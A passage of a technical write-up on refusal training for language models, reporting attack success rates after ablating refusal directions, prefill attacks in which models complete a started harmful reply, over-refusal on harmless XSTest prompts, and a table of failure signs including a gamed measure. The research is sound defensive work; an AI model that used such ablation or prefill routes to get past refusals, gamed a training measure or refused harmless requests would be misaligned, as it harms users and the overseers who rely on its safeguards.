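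The other experiment varied the penalty weight, λ. Before training, 54.8% of attacks succeeded. Training with λ = 0 reduced this to 0.1%, but the model answered only 40.8% of harmless prompts. With λ = 2, 1.8% of attacks succeeded and the model answered 94.5% of harmless prompts. Nearly all of the refusals that the penalty prevented had contributed almost nothing to safety. This is good evidence for the distinction between the two kinds of breadth, but it comes from one small model, and the researchers did not check how many independent mechanisms remained at each weight.

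The number of mechanisms is also less certain than the ten rounds suggest. Removing all ten directions from the finished Llama 3 model let only 1% of harmful requests succeed, compared with 97% in a version trained by removing one direction at a time. But five of the ten directions were hardly active on any prompts, and a new search found a different direction whose removal let 17% of harmful requests through. The model was better protected than before, but removing a single direction could still weaken that protection.

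Backup mechanisms inside the activations also don't guarantee that a model stays safe later in its reply. When a reply already contained the start of a harmful answer, the new Llama 3 model completed it more than 80% of the time, while the Gemma and Qwen models did so at most 5.5% of the time. A trainer should test separately whether a model still refuses after losing one direction and whether it still refuses once its reply has started to give a harmful answer.

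Some penalties would discourage backup directions for refusal. Suppose training moves weapons questions by 1 along each of four directions, any of which is enough to trigger refusal. If the penalty exempts only one direction on weapons questions, it is 3 for the other three, even if they never affect chemistry homework. To avoid this, the trainer can exempt all four directions or apply the penalty only to the retain set. Coalson and Hong's method takes the second approach with its KL penalty.

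### Faults in the reference model

Coalson and Hong also trained Llama 2 7B, which initially answered only 72% of the harmless XSTest prompts. A KL penalty would have reinforced those unnecessary refusals, so they replaced it with ordinary training on harmless answers, taking the XSTest answers from Llama 3 8B. This worked better than KL in preliminary tests, but the finished model answered only 46% of the harmless XSTest prompts, down from 72%, so over-refusal had other causes too.

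### Signs and checks

| Failure | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Rerouting through other features | The penalty stays low while refusals of near misses rise | Repeat the feature search on the trained model |
| Rerouting through later layers | The penalised layer matches the reference model but the replies do not | Restore the reference activation at that layer and see whether the fault remains |
| Gamed measure | The penalised score improves but a separate measure of the same trait does not | Use a judge or detector that had no part in training, and compare the full range of scores |
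| Unstable training | Replies become incoherent with a heavy weight on many features | Lower the weight and measure coherence separately from safety |
| Safety only in the opening tokens | KL divergence from the pre-training model along harmful replies drops after the first few tokens | Test whether the model still refuses after a reply has started badly |
| Refusal through one mechanism | Removing one direction stops most refusals | Remove it, search for another direction, and repeat |
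| Fault in the reference model | KL divergence is near zero on a prompt that the model handles badly | Review the reference model's answer to every retained prompt |
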